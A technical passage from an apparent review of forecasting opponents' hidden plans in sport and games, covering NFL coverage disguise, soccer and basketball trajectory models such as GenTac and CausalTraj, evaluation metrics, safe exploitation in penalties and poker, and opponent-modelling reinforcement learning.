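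Song and colleagues show a more elaborate example. Before the snap, the defence's two safeties seemed ready to guard the deep left and right halves of the field. Instead, the outside cornerbacks dropped into those halves, and the safeties stepped forward into the middle. Three seconds before the snap, the model predicted the ordinary coverage with the safeties deep, but its prediction was correct by the time the ball arrived.

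The NFL counts disguises by comparing two models' predictions. One model estimates what the quarterback is seeing before the snap, and the other classifies the coverage afterwards (NFL's *Next Gen Stats*, 2025). If a defence shows a two-high zone and then plays single-high man, the system records a disguise. The league says it took the idea from Bajaj and Sandwar's entry. Song and colleagues use a rougher measure, which rates a defence as more deceptive when their model predicts its players' duties less accurately before the snap. By this measure, the Chiefs disguised the most in 2024, and Tampa Bay and San Francisco were among the easiest to read.

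Both methods measure how often a program mispredicts a defence's coverage, which is not quite the same as how well the defence hides its plan. A defence might line up identically on every play, then play man a quarter of the time and zone otherwise. Its appearance would reveal nothing, but the program would always forecast zone and so record a disguise on only 25% of plays. Another defence with the same mix might always show the opposite of what it will play. A program trained on the rest of the league would record a disguise every time, but a quarterback who had studied the team's film could read it perfectly.

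Mutual information, which Ye and colleagues used to train their model of an escaped prisoner, would distinguish these two defences. The mutual information between a team's appearance before the snap and its coverage is 0 for the defence that always looks the same and 0.81 bits for the defence that always shows the opposite, which is all the uncertainty in a 25:75 choice. Real defences fall between the two. Estimating the mutual information for one team would take many plays, since its coaches can change what they show from week to week.

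Low accuracy before the snap can also have causes unrelated to deception. A team may use coverages that are rare in the model's training data, or its defenders may line up badly.

### Whether disguise works

Most available figures on performance against disguised coverages are for individual players. In the early weeks of the 2025 season, the Eagles disguised their coverage on 45% of defensive snaps, the third-highest rate in the league, according to PFF (2025). At that point, Jaxson Dart, a rookie quarterback for the New York Giants, had a passer rating of 48.1 against disguised coverages, 32nd among 33 quarterbacks. Passer rating combines completions, yards, touchdowns and interceptions on a scale from 0 to 158.3.

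Drake Maye of New England did much better. NFL's *11 insane next gen stats entering week 11* reports that Maye led the league that season with 700 yards and six touchdowns against disguised coverages. These totals depend partly on how often defences disguised their coverages against him. Both quarterbacks' figures fit the idea that quarterbacks differ in how well they handle disguise, but neither shows how much disguise hurts an offence on average. Dart's rating came from his first few games, and a fair test would compare it with his rating against undisguised coverages.

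Such a comparison across the whole league would still be hard to interpret, because defences choose when to disguise. A coach might save his disguises for third down with many yards to go, when most passes gain too few yards anyway, or use them more against an inexperienced quarterback. Either choice would make disguise look more effective than it is. Using them most against the best passers would make it look less effective. Disguise also has drawbacks, since a safety who pretends to guard one area has farther to run to reach another.

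Even comparing disguised and plain coverages in the same situation, against the same quarterback, could mislead. If a defence mixes the two as well as possible, both should give the same average result, just as a good penalty taker scores equally often on each side. Finding no difference would therefore not show that disguise is useless. If the defence stopped disguising its coverages, quarterbacks could trust what they saw before every snap, and the plain coverages would do worse.

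## Forecasting movement when several plans are possible

The coverage models in American football choose from a fixed list of duties. Open play in soccer and basketball has no such list, so researchers usually forecast the movement itself. Their models take the last few seconds of tracking data and predict where every player will be over the next few seconds. Hidden plans still matter because players who have moved the same way for a few seconds can then make very different runs.

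### Why the average path is a poor forecast

Suppose a winger is equally likely to cut left or right, and that two seconds from now he will be 5 metres to one side or the other. A model that makes a single forecast, $x$ metres to the right of the middle, has an average squared error of

$$\tfrac12(x-5)^2+\tfrac12(x+5)^2=x^2+25$$

The error is smallest at $x=0$, so the best single forecast is that the player will go straight ahead, which he never does. If he cuts right 70% of the time, the best forecast is 2 metres to the right, but he will never be there either.

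The problem remains when error is measured as plain distance, as in ADE. If the winger's position varies by about a metre around the end of each cut, a forecast in the middle misses by about 5.1 metres on average, while a forecast that picks one cut misses by about 5.7. The middle forecast scores better even though it wrongly describes what the winger will do. The middle may still be a sensible place for a defender to wait.

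Asking a model for several forecasts helps only if its training allows them to differ. *Multiple Future Prediction Leveraging Synthetic Trajectories* (2020) reports that a model trained to bring all its forecasts close to the one recorded path produces averages of the likely futures. The problem can also go unnoticed, because match data contain only one outcome of each situation. As *Diverse Trajectory Forecasting with Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) points out, a model can then score well by forecasting that outcome and leaving out the others.

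A better model learns a probability distribution over paths and draws samples from it. If the winger is equally likely to cut left or right, about half the samples will show each. The samples can still miss rare plans. If he cuts right only one time in ten, there is about a 12% chance that 20 independent samples from a perfect model will all show him cutting left.

### A sampled code for the unseen plan

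One way to produce distinct futures is to draw a latent variable, or code, as the Graph Imputer does for players who are off screen. For forecasting, let $x$ be the movement so far, $y$ the future movement and $z$ the code. The model's distribution over futures is

$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)\,dz$$

To make a forecast, the model draws $z$ from $p(z\mid x)$, and a network called the decoder turns $x$ and $z$ into paths. The encoder, a network used only in training, also sees the true future and proposes codes from $q(z\mid x,y)$. A common training loss is

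$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{z\sim q(z\mid x,y)}\big\|y-\hat y(x,z)\big\|^2+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat y$ is the decoder's path. KL measures how far the encoder's codes differ from those the model would draw on its own, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

For the winger, the encoder might use −1 for a cut to the left and +1 for a cut to the right. The decoder then learns a realistic path for each code instead of an average of the two. This works only because the encoder receives the winger's actual movement as input. *TacSIm* (Wen, Wang and Wang, 2026) gives a similar loss for filling in off-camera players, but the encoder in its formula receives only the observed positions. If the formula is taken literally, the code carries no information about the hidden movement, and the squared error pushes the decoder back towards the average.

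Nothing in this training makes the code correspond to a real intention. Swapping the meanings of −1 and +1 would give the same forecasts, and a code of many numbers can mix the choice of run with the player's speed, a bounce of the ball or an error in the tracking. The encoder also learns only from what happened, so a winger who planned to go left but turned right because a defender blocked him gets the code for a cut to the right. If $\beta$ is too large, the decoder may ignore the code. To check for a connection with real plans, a club could test whether plays with the same call tend to get similar codes in its own matches, where it knows the calls.

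### Turning noise into paths

Rao, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *GenTac*, forecast soccer with a diffusion model, the method that Capellera and colleagues used to fill gaps in players' paths. Training mixes the true future paths $y$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$y^{(s)}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,y+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\epsilon,\qquad \mathcal L=\mathbb E\big\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(y^{(s)},x,s)\big\|^2$$

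The number $\bar\alpha_s$ falls as the step $s$ goes from 1 to 100, so later steps contain less of the true path and more noise. The past movement $x$ stays free of noise. The network's estimate of the noise is $\hat\epsilon$. Forecasting means running the steps backwards, from 100 to 1.

This loss is also a squared error, so it may seem odd that the samples are not averages. The winger shows why. Write his two possible positions as −1 and +1, each unit standing for 5 metres. If his noisy position is $u$, the best estimate of his true position is

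$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,u}{1-\bar\alpha_s}\right)$$

Near the start of a forecast, with $\bar\alpha_s=0.1$ and $u=0.2$, this value is 0.07, or 35 centimetres to the right of the middle. Later, with $\bar\alpha_s=0.9$ and $u=0.5$, it is above 0.999, or almost the full 5 metres. The process begins near the average, and random differences then push each sample towards one cut or the other.

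GenTac removes noise from all the players' paths together. At every stage, its attention layers compare the players with one another, so if a sample shows the winger cutting inside, the full-back's path can change to fit. GenTac generates future movement in 0.2-second segments and adds each segment to the history before starting the next.

GenTac starts each segment from more than 200 new random numbers, so it doesn't represent a single plan for the whole five seconds. A run that looks planned continues only because GenTac bases later segments on the movement it has already generated. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that tracking data does not record coaches' intentions or players' thoughts, and they describe GenTac as a model of observable behaviour patterns.

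### How GenTac's errors grow

Rao and colleagues tested GenTac on 2,838 fifteen-second clips of soccer. The clips come from only two and a half matches and add up to nearly 12 hours, so many of them must overlap. For each clip, the model received four seconds of history and generated 20 futures. This table gives the ADE in metres, averaged over all moments up to the time shown:

| Forecast | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
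|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams, best of 20 | 0.62 | 1.34 | 2.24 | 3.32 | 4.55 |
| Both teams, average of 20 | 0.70 | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.94 | 5.39 |
| One team, given the other's future, best of 20 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.30 |
| One team, given the other's future, average of 20 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 1.15 | 1.54 |

When the model forecast both teams, its error grew more than sevenfold from one second to five. The error at the final moment was larger still, rising from 1.22 metres to 10.80 for the best sample. At five seconds, the best sample's average displacement error was only 16% lower than the average sample's. Either the 20 sampled futures were similar, or none of them could be accurate for all 22 players at once.

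A much simpler forecast assumes that every player keeps his current speed and direction. Qi, Yang and Ma tested this forecast on other soccer matches in *Learning Group Interactions and Semantic Intentions for Multi-Object Trajectory Prediction* (2024). With a single guess, it had an ADE of 4.32, presumably in metres, over 4.8 seconds. The comparison is rough because the matches differ, but an ADE of 4.55 metres is not evidence that a model has worked out a team's plan.

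GenTac was more accurate when it generated movement in shorter segments. Using segments of one video frame (0.04 seconds) instead of 0.2 seconds cut the best-of-20 average displacement error for both teams at five seconds by 40%, to 2.74 metres. For forecasts of one team, the error fell only from 1.30 to 1.14 metres. Rao and colleagues call the gain marginal, which fits the one-team result but not the result for both teams. They use 0.2-second segments because these need a fifth as many steps.

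### What the other team's future gives away

The 1.30-metre error in the table, down from 4.55, is for one-team forecasts, in which GenTac received the other team's true path over the same five seconds. That path reveals a lot, because a defender who follows an attacker for five seconds shows where the attacker went. No defender, coach or program has this information during play, so the result does not mean that GenTac can predict an opponent to within 1.30 metres.

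The two tasks also differ in size, with 22 players to forecast in one and 11 in the other. Each sample in the one-team task therefore has fewer players to get right, and mistakes about the opponents cannot build up from one segment to the next. Rao and colleagues say they add noise only to the target team's future, so the model may have received the ball's true path too. The average sample's error fell just as sharply, from 5.39 metres to 1.54, so choosing the best of 20 samples is not the main reason for the drop. A cleaner comparison would measure the error for the same 11 players with and without giving the model their opponents' future movements.

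Error also drops in other sports when the model is given the other team's future movement. The best-of-20 average displacement error at five seconds fell from 1.33 metres to 0.32 in basketball and from 2.29 to 1.06 in American football. An analyst can still use such forecasts to explore how a team might respond to a given movement, but has to supply that movement.

### Why the best of many flatters a model

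Best-of-20 scores, which count only the closest of 20 forecasts, are common because a match shows only one outcome, and it seems unfair to penalise a model for also predicting other reasonable ones. But, as with estimates of unseen players, nobody can tell in advance which forecast is best. Suppose a player is equally likely to finish anywhere in a circle with a radius of 10 metres. A program that picks 20 random points in the circle will usually have one within a little over 2 metres of where he finishes, but a typical point will miss by about 9 metres.

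These scores can also reward wrong probabilities. Suppose the winger cuts left 90% of the time, and consider a model that draws left with probability $q$. The chance that none of its 20 samples shows the cut he makes is

$$0.9\,(1-q)^{20}+0.1\,q^{20}$$

A model that gives the common cut its true probability, $q=0.9$, misses the attacker's choice about 1.2% of the time. The chance of a miss is smallest at about $q=0.53$, where it is less than one in a million. The model with the best score therefore gives the two cuts almost equal probability, and a defender who trusted it would guard far too much against the rare one.

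Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, studied the same effect for continuous positions. They calculated that, with many samples, the best-scoring distribution is roughly the square root of the true one, rescaled to add up to 1. In a one-dimensional test with 256 samples, the best-scoring bell curve was about 1.4 times as wide as the true one. They recommend also reporting the log-likelihood, which penalises a model for spreading its probability too widely.

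When a model chooses a few forecasts deliberately instead of sampling them, the scoring method can affect whether it clusters them or spreads them out. Benchmarks for self-driving cars typically allow six forecasts. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, found that models can improve their distance score on these benchmarks by placing several forecasts close together around the most likely future, though this can leave out other possible futures. Scores that count how often any forecast lands near the true position instead encourage models to spread their forecasts out. Knoche and colleagues recommend first training a model to estimate the probabilities well, then selecting the forecasts that suit each score.

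### Scoring players together

Another problem arises when a score chooses the best sample separately for each player. Suppose a model generates $k$ future scenes with $N$ players and $F$ time steps. Let $e_{it}^{j}$ be the distance between player $i$'s forecast position in scene $j$ and his true position at time $t$. The usual score and the joint score are

$$\text{minADE}=\frac1N\sum_i\min_j\frac1F\sum_t e_{it}^{j},\qquad \text{minJADE}=\min_j\frac1{NF}\sum_i\sum_t e_{it}^{j}$$

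The usual score can combine the winger's path from one scene with the full-back's path from another, even if the two paths would never occur together, whereas the joint score must use the same scene for every player.

Suppose an attack has two plays, and each of its five players makes a different run in each play. A model that chooses every player's run independently can produce 32 combinations, only two of which are real plays. If it generates 20 samples, each player's correct run will almost certainly appear in at least one of them, so its minADE, calculated separately for each player, will be close to zero. But there is only a 47% chance that at least one sample contains all five correct runs. A model that has learned the two plays will almost always include the correct play in its 20 samples.

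Teoh (2026), in *Coherent Multi-Agent Trajectory Forecasting in Team Sports with CausalTraj*, built a model to do well on the joint score. CausalTraj forecasts one short step at a time. At each step, it gives a mixture of eight bell-shaped distributions for the movement $\Delta X$ of all the players and the ball:

$$p(\Delta X_{t+1}\mid X_{1:t})=\sum_{m=1}^{8}\pi_m\,\mathcal N(\Delta X_{t+1};\mu_m,\Sigma_m)$$

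Each component $m$ describes a movement for the whole scene, such as the ball going left while two defenders turn towards it, and has probability $\pi_m$. Within a component, each player's remaining variation is independent of the others', but all players share the same component, which keeps their movements compatible. The program samples a step, moves everyone and then calculates a new mixture from the updated scene.

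Teoh tested CausalTraj on basketball tracking data from the National Basketball Association (NBA). Each model received two seconds of movement by ten players and the ball, and generated 20 futures of four seconds. Its main rivals were LED, a diffusion model, and MoFlow, which uses a related method. The errors in metres over the four seconds were:

| Model | minADE, player by player | minJADE, whole scene |
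|---|---|---|
| LED | 0.81 | 1.63 |
| MoFlow | 0.71 | 1.69 |
| MoFlow, trained for joint accuracy | 0.89 | 1.72 |
| CausalTraj | 0.77 | 1.34 |

MoFlow was the most accurate for individual players, but CausalTraj's joint error was 21% lower. Part of this advantage comes from how Teoh built scenes for the other models. LED and the standard MoFlow produce numbered forecasts for each player, and Teoh combined the forecasts that shared a number, although neither model had learned to make them fit together. Training MoFlow for joint accuracy did not improve its best joint score, but it substantially lowered the average error of its scenes. Teoh left out average errors because they can favour a model that always makes one safe forecast.

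CausalTraj's advantage was much smaller in American football. Over two seconds, its joint error was 1.12 yards, compared with 1.16 for MoFlow. Its predicted basketball scenes also contained some impossible events, such as a player carrying the ball despite a large gap between them.

Other models also perform differently on individual and joint accuracy. Capellera and colleagues report that their diffusion model ranked fourth on NBA data when they scored players separately, but first when they scored whole scenes. In *SRA* (2026), an added component made forecasts for individual American football players more accurate but joint forecasts less accurate, raising the joint ADE from 0.581 to 0.603.

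A low joint error shows that a model can generate movements that fit together, but the score counts only the best of 20 forecasts and doesn't show that the model has identified a plan. CausalTraj has no variable that lasts for a whole play. Like GenTac, it predicts each step from the movement so far, including the steps it has already generated.

### Forecasts with named plans

Some researchers give their models labels for tactics or goals, which makes the hidden variable easier to interpret. Qi and colleagues had 25 trained annotators watch animations of NBA tracking data and choose from 16 tactics, such as a fast break, a pick-and-roll or man-to-man defence. For each of 8,238 scenes, the annotators labelled both teams' tactics during the two seconds of input to the model and the four seconds it had to forecast.

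The model is a diffusion model that uses the labels for the first two seconds to guide its paths. At each stage it makes two estimates of the noise. One, $\hat\epsilon_A$, uses only the players' movement, and the other, $\hat\epsilon_G$, also uses the tactics. It combines them as

$$\hat\epsilon=\hat\epsilon_A+s\,(\hat\epsilon_G-\hat\epsilon_A)$$

Qi and colleagues set $s$ to 0.1, so the tactics move the estimate only a tenth of the way. Over four seconds, the best of the model's 20 predictions had an average displacement error of 0.84 metres, compared with 0.89 metres for LED.

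The model also predicts each team's next tactic, which comes closer to inferring a plan. Its first choice was correct 60.2% of the time, but it had been given the current tactic, which someone would have to identify first during a match. A simple model was right 34.6% of the time when given only the players' movement and 53.3% when also given the current tactics. Qi and colleagues also didn't test the most obvious rule, which is to predict that each team will continue with its current tactic.

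These labels have clear meanings, unlike an unlabelled code, but they describe what annotators saw, which may not be what the team planned. If a team called a pick-and-roll but abandoned it, the annotators would probably have labelled whatever it did instead. For soccer, Qi and colleagues had no human labels and used a program to sort movements into 16 groups. Membership in the same group is even weaker evidence of a shared intention than a shared human label.

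A simple rule can also define a player's goal. *Monte Carlo Pass Search for Setpieces* (2026) describes a simulator for soccer set pieces that first samples a destination for every player, meaning where he will be when the ball arrives, and then generates a path to it. These destinations are easy to check against tracking data, but a player may not end up where he wanted to be, especially if a defender held him up.

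GenTac also labels movement as one of 15 kinds of event, such as a goal, a clearance or winning the ball. It identified the correct event in 53.7% of 423 test clips of real movement. Always answering "ball win" would have been right 36.9% of the time, because 156 of the clips show that event. GenTac can label the futures it generates in the same way to estimate how likely each event is. But these events are outcomes, and several different plans can lead to the same one.

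### Forecasting a group's intention

In *Beyond the Individual*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to forecast the intention of a whole group, which they define as a shared goal that appears through coordinated actions. Their SHOT dataset contains 1,979 short video clips of NBA games. It records each player's position, posture, gaze, head direction, speed and role, several of which tracking data usually leaves out.

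Given the first ten frames of a clip, about 0.4 seconds, the model predicts when a shot will come. The task is narrower than its name suggests because every clip contains a shot, so the model doesn't have to predict whether the team intends to shoot or what play it is running. Its average error was 15.6 frames, or about 0.6 seconds. Only about one in 125 of the shots it predicted matched a real one (a precision of 0.008), and it found 17.6% of the real shots.

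Zhang and colleagues compare this timing error with errors of 26.7 to 30.2 frames for three programs that locate actions in video. Those programs processed the entire clip, including the shot, and their estimates of when it happened were still off by more than a second on average, so they were probably a poor match for the task. A more useful comparison would be to always predict the average shot time from the training clips.

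SHOT could support a better test of whether a model can infer a plan. Zhang and colleagues sorted its clips into 54 tactical categories by the number of passes and pick-and-rolls, whether a player drove to the basket, and the type of shot. The test could require a model to predict the category from a clip's opening frames, although even these categories describe the completed play, which may differ from the plan.

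Some forecasting models contain a component that their designers call "team intention", but it may not represent a plan. If they train the model only to predict positions accurately, the component may store anything that helps with that, such as which team has the ball. To show that it represents a plan, researchers would have to compare it with information from outside the tracking data, such as the play the team called.

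### Imitating a team's style

A model may also learn how a team usually plays without being able to predict what the team is about to do. Wen and colleagues created TacSIm to measure how well programs imitate the tactics of real teams. They reconstructed players' positions from broadcasts of 140 Premier League matches in the 2024–25 season, filling in the positions of players who were off camera. Each program tested receives only the first frame of a possession and generates the rest of it in a simulated soccer game.

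With only one frame, the program can't use the players' earlier movement as evidence of a plan, so it has to generate a likely continuation from their starting positions. The benchmark then compares only the ball's path with the real one. It divides the pitch into a grid and measures the overlap between the cells on the two paths:

$$S=\frac{\text{cells on both paths}}{\text{cells on either path}}$$

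It averages this with a score for how similar the movements are. On a grid of 15 by 10 cells, the program that was most accurate at three seconds scored 50.9%, then 39.4% at five seconds and 28.4% at ten. The score of a program that simply copied the actions in its training data fell from 37.9% to 8.6%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the movement scores do not seem to match their formula. According to Wen and colleagues, the score compares lists of how often the ball visited each cell. Such lists contain no negative numbers, so the formula would give at least 50% even to two paths with no cells in common, but many of the reported movement scores are below 30%.

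The benchmark is also a weak test of style because it penalizes any predicted ball path that differs from the one in the match, even if it fits the team's usual style. Lucey and colleagues' maps of ball movement, which they used to identify teams, come closer to measuring style because they combine many possessions.

Rao and colleagues tested style more directly by giving GenTac extra training on matches of Auckland FC, a club in Australia's A-League. They then forecast Auckland's movement from its opponents' true paths. The extra training taught the model how widely Auckland's players usually spread out, and the average error in the area covered by the team at five seconds fell from 652 square metres to 336. But the model got worse at predicting where each player would go, with average ADE at five seconds rising from 1.65 metres to 2.04.

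## Choosing a response to an uncertain opponent

A player can *exploit* an opponent by choosing the response that does best against the predicted behaviour. If the prediction is wrong, the opponent may be able to exploit the player in return. The player can instead play safe, with a strategy that does reasonably well against any opponent.

### What exploiting a prediction puts at risk

The penalty kick shows the size of the risk. With the scoring rates from Palacios-Huerta's data, a kicker who goes left 38% of the time scores 79.6% of his penalties whatever the goalkeeper does. Suppose film suggests that a particular goalkeeper does not go left at the ideal rate of 42%. The kicker can then score more often by always choosing one side, but he scores less often than before if the goalkeeper works out which side it is:

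| Goalkeeper's predicted share of dives to the left | Best side for the kicker | Gain if the prediction is right | Loss if the goalkeeper always guesses correctly | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Left | 4.3 points | 21.6 points | 83% |
| 50% | Right | 1.9 points | 9.6 points | 83% |
| 70% | Right | 6.5 points | 9.6 points | 60% |

*StratFormer* (2026), which describes a poker-playing model, defines the *exploitability* of a strategy as the extra payoff an opponent can get by countering it perfectly. The exploitability of always kicking right is 9.6 percentage points, and that of the safe mix is zero.

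The last column comes from a method called the *restricted Nash response*. As *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) explains, the player assumes that his opponent follows the predicted strategy with probability $p$ and otherwise plays the best counter to whatever the player does. The player then chooses his best strategy under that assumption. Against a goalkeeper who seems to go left half the time, the kicker should keep to the safe mix if $p$ is below 83% and always kick right if it is higher.

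This method gives the same strategies as setting a limit on the possible loss and exploiting the opponent as much as that limit allows. A kicker who will risk no more than 2 percentage points can reduce his share of left kicks from 38% to 30%. Against the goalkeeper who goes left half the time, this gains him only 0.4 percentage points.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) uses a stricter definition of safety, under which a player must still expect at least the value of the game. A kicker taking a single penalty can't exploit anyone under this rule, because every deviation from his safe mix lowers the payoff he can guarantee. A longer contest leaves more room to exploit an opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes earlier work by Ganzfried and Sandholm in which a player has an explicit safety allowance that depends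 partly on the match so far.

These guarantees require a solution to the game, or at least a good approximation of one. Because the best programs for large poker games only approximate the safe strategy, Jeary and Turrini measure safety against the worst result that the approximate strategy could suffer. *StratFormer* was tested on a game with only 936 information sets, and *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* is also limited to games small enough for a computer to find the perfect counter-strategy, which nobody can do for a soccer match.

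A program can also learn from experience when to exploit an opponent. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program against a varied group of flawed opponents and let it use information from earlier hands. It learned to exploit weak play, including by opponents unlike those in training, and did no worse than before against opponents who played the safe strategy. Such tests cover only opponents the researchers chose, so they do not establish the most the program could lose to a new one.

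### Acting now or waiting for more evidence

A player on the field often has a third option, which is to wait. Suppose a defender thinks an attacker will go right with probability $b$. If the defender commits to a side, he stops the attack 80% of the time when he is right and 20% when he is wrong. If he holds a position in the middle, he stops it 60% of the time either way. These figures are invented for the example. Committing to the right succeeds with probability

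$$0.8b+0.2(1-b)=0.2+0.6b$$

which is higher than 60% only when $b$ is above two thirds. By symmetry, he should commit to the left when $b$ is below one third, and otherwise hold the middle. A small change in his belief can therefore change his best response completely, while a large one may make no difference.

Now suppose that by waiting a moment he will see a cue that is right 85% of the time. The value of waiting depends on what he already believes:

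| Chance that the attacker goes right | Best choice now | Success now | Success with the cue | Most that waiting can cost and still be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Hold the middle | 60.0% | 71.0% | 11.0 points |
| 70% | Commit right | 62.0% | 71.0% | 9.0 points |
| 90% | Commit right | 74.0% | 74.7% | 0.7 points |
| 95% | Commit right | 77.0% | 77.0% | 0 |

If the defender is already 95% sure of the right, the cue is worthless, because even a cue pointing left would leave him 77% sure and he would still commit to the right. Evidence has value only if it might change the response. An attacker who can fake the cue makes it less reliable, and so less worth waiting for.

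Poker has similar boundaries between best responses. In *Kuhn poker*, a two-player game with three cards, two numbers describe the second player's strategy: how often he bluffs with the lowest card and how often he calls a bet with the middle one. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti et al., 2026) shows that the possible pairs fall into six regions, each with its own best response. An opponent model only has to place the second player in the correct region, so an error in its estimate matters most near a boundary.

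### From a fogged view to a map of destinations

In more complicated games, programs usually learn their responses by *reinforcement learning*, which means playing many games and favouring the actions that lead to higher rewards. Petran and Edelkamp used it in their food-gathering game, where fog hides everything beyond a fixed distance from the agent. They added a model of where the opponent is heading and measured when it helped. The system works in four steps:

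1. **Observing.** The model receives what the agent can see now and up to 50 earlier views. It also receives the change from each view to the next, which shows, for example, that the opponent has just disappeared into the fog.
2. **Predicting.** A *transformer*, a neural network built on attention, turns this sequence into a map that gives each cell a probability of being the opponent's destination.
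3. **Labelling.** After each game, the program works backwards through the record. It labels each moment with the next food that the opponent reached, or with the opponent's final position if it reached no more. It then blurs the label over the neighbouring cells, so that a near miss counts as a smaller error than a distant one.
4. **Acting.** The map joins the agent's other inputs as an extra layer on the grid. A second network, the *action-value network*, estimates the total future reward from each move, and after training the agent takes the move with the highest estimate.

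If $G(c)$ is the blurred label for cell $c$ and $\hat G(c)$ the predicted probability, the training of the transformer minimises

$$\sum_c G(c)\left[\log G(c)-\log\hat G(c)\right]$$

The action-value network learns from its own later estimates. In simplified form, its target for a move at time $t$ is

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\max_a Q(o_{t+1},a,\hat G_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward, $Q$ is the network's estimate for action $a$ given the next view $o_{t+1}$ and the next map, and $\gamma=0.985$ gives slightly less weight to later rewards. Most moves earn nothing, so news of a reward has to pass back through a long chain of estimates. Petran and Edelkamp also tried a version that adds up three steps of real rewards before relying on an estimate, which made learning easier.

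The transformer had to be trained first, on games between simple scripted agents. When both networks started from scratch, the transformer's early maps were no better than noise, so the action-value network learned to ignore them and kept ignoring them after they improved.

### When the map helped

Petran and Edelkamp compared this agent with a baseline that had the same action-value network but no destination map. Both trained against a *greedy* opponent, which heads for the nearest food and turns away if it estimates that the learner is closer. One playing area had seven pieces of food scattered behind walls, and the other had five close together in the centre. The agents could see either two or five cells away. Each setting had three training runs.

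The game is symmetric, so its value to each agent is half the food, or 3.5 pieces in the sparse area. With three-step learning, the agent with the map collected 95% of that value when it could see two cells and 99.9% when it could see five. The baseline collected 77% and 88%.

These percentages are results against one scripted opponent, so they do not mean that the agent was nearly unbeatable. The value of a game, by contrast, is the score a player can guarantee against any opponent. In the dense area, both agents sometimes scored more than this value, which is possible only because the greedy opponent plays imperfectly.

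With one-step learning, many of the baseline's training runs failed. In the sparse area, one of three runs collapsed completely when the agent could see two cells, and all three finished at 37–46% of the game's value when it could see five. In the dense area with the two-cell view, all three finished at 47–68%. None of the runs with the map collapsed.

To find out whether the map mattered during play, Petran and Edelkamp replaced it with zeros after training. The table gives the results for the sparse area with three-step learning, in pieces of food:

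| Opponent | Cells visible | Food collected with the map | Lead over the baseline | Lead with the map blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2 | 3.33 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy | 5 | 3.50 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random target | 2 | 2.77 | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random target | 5 | 2.81 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | 2 | 2.09 | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | 5 | 2.29 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Blanking the map removed the agent's whole lead over the baseline in five of the six cases. The drop in food was largest against the greedy opponent when the agent could see only two cells, which fits the idea that predictions help more when the agent can see less. With one-step learning, the agent still led by 0.28 to 0.92 pieces without the map. In those settings, the extra model had mainly helped by making training more stable.

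The blanking test is not conclusive, because an action-value network that has always received a map may play badly when the map is all zeros. Giving it a map from a different game would be a fairer test. The baseline also lacked the record of up to 50 earlier views, so part of the agent's lead may have come from memory rather than from predicting the opponent. The lead shrank when Petran and Edelkamp repeated the comparison with an added estimate of where things were, which supports this concern. When the agents could see five cells, the map's lead over the baseline fell from 0.96 pieces to 0.04, though at two cells it fell only from 0.90 to 0.60. These averages combine one-step and three-step learning.

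The random-target opponent picks a piece of food at random and heads for it. The learner had never played against this opponent, so its lead of 0.31 to 0.52 pieces suggests that the skill carries over to some new opponents. But the transformer's first training games had included the random-target opponent. The 0.31 lead also varied between training runs by as much as its own size, so it could be due to chance.

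The tracker sees through the fog and tries to reach the food nearest the learner before the learner does. Its plan depends on the learner's position, which the learner already knows, so predicting the tracker's destination adds little. With this strategy, the tracker gives up about 2.2 pieces of its own food to take about one from the learner.

The map also helped little where food was plentiful. In the dense area, its lead over the baseline was at most 0.23 pieces whenever the baseline had trained successfully, because an agent that loses the race to one piece can turn to another nearby. A soccer defender is in a similar position when a teammate is close enough to cover for a wrong guess.

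### Learning what to predict

Petran and Edelkamp chose in advance to predict the opponent's destination. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues argue that the most useful prediction depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, it is most useful to predict the opponent's next move, but a chess player also needs to think about positions several moves ahead.

Their system, MIX, has four networks. One summarises evidence about the opponents' next actions, another about what they can see, and a third about the future state of the game. The last summarises evidence about the agent's own future reward, so it can ignore anything about the opponents that does not affect the result. If $e^k$ is the list of numbers from network $k$, MIX combines them as

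$$z=\sum_{k=1}^{4}w^k\odot e^k$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists item by item. The weights $w^k$ for each item add up to 1 across the four networks, and MIX learns them together with its playing strategy. It needs the opponents' private information only in training.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested MIX on four tasks against three other opponent-modelling methods and an agent with no opponent model:

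- **Kuhn poker.** MIX did about as well as a method that predicts the opponent's next action and current observation, and better than the rest.
- **Predator and prey.** The agent has a limited view and scores by touching exactly one of three pursuers at a time. MIX did best overall, and its lead was largest when the pursuers' strategies differed most.
- **Food gathering.** Two agents can see everything but have to cooperate to collect some of the food. MIX was usually best, although a method that predicts future states equalled or slightly beat it when the opponents were similar to one another.
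- **Soccer.** One attacker starts with the ball against a goalkeeper, two defenders in front and three chasing. MIX scored clearly higher than the others over 20 training runs.

No single prediction worked well in every task. An agent that used only the future-reward network did well in the predator and food-gathering tasks but poorly in poker. In poker, the network that predicts the opponent's observations was best because those observations include the hidden card. Predicting the opponents' next actions worked well in soccer but poorly in most other tasks.

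The soccer result is weak evidence about reading a team's plan. All six opponents followed the same built-in program at medium difficulty, so the attacker never had to work out which strategy it faced. The attacker could also see everything on the pitch. In all four tasks, the opponents kept their strategies fixed, and Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues leave adaptive opponents to future work.

### Choosing a line-up and substitutions

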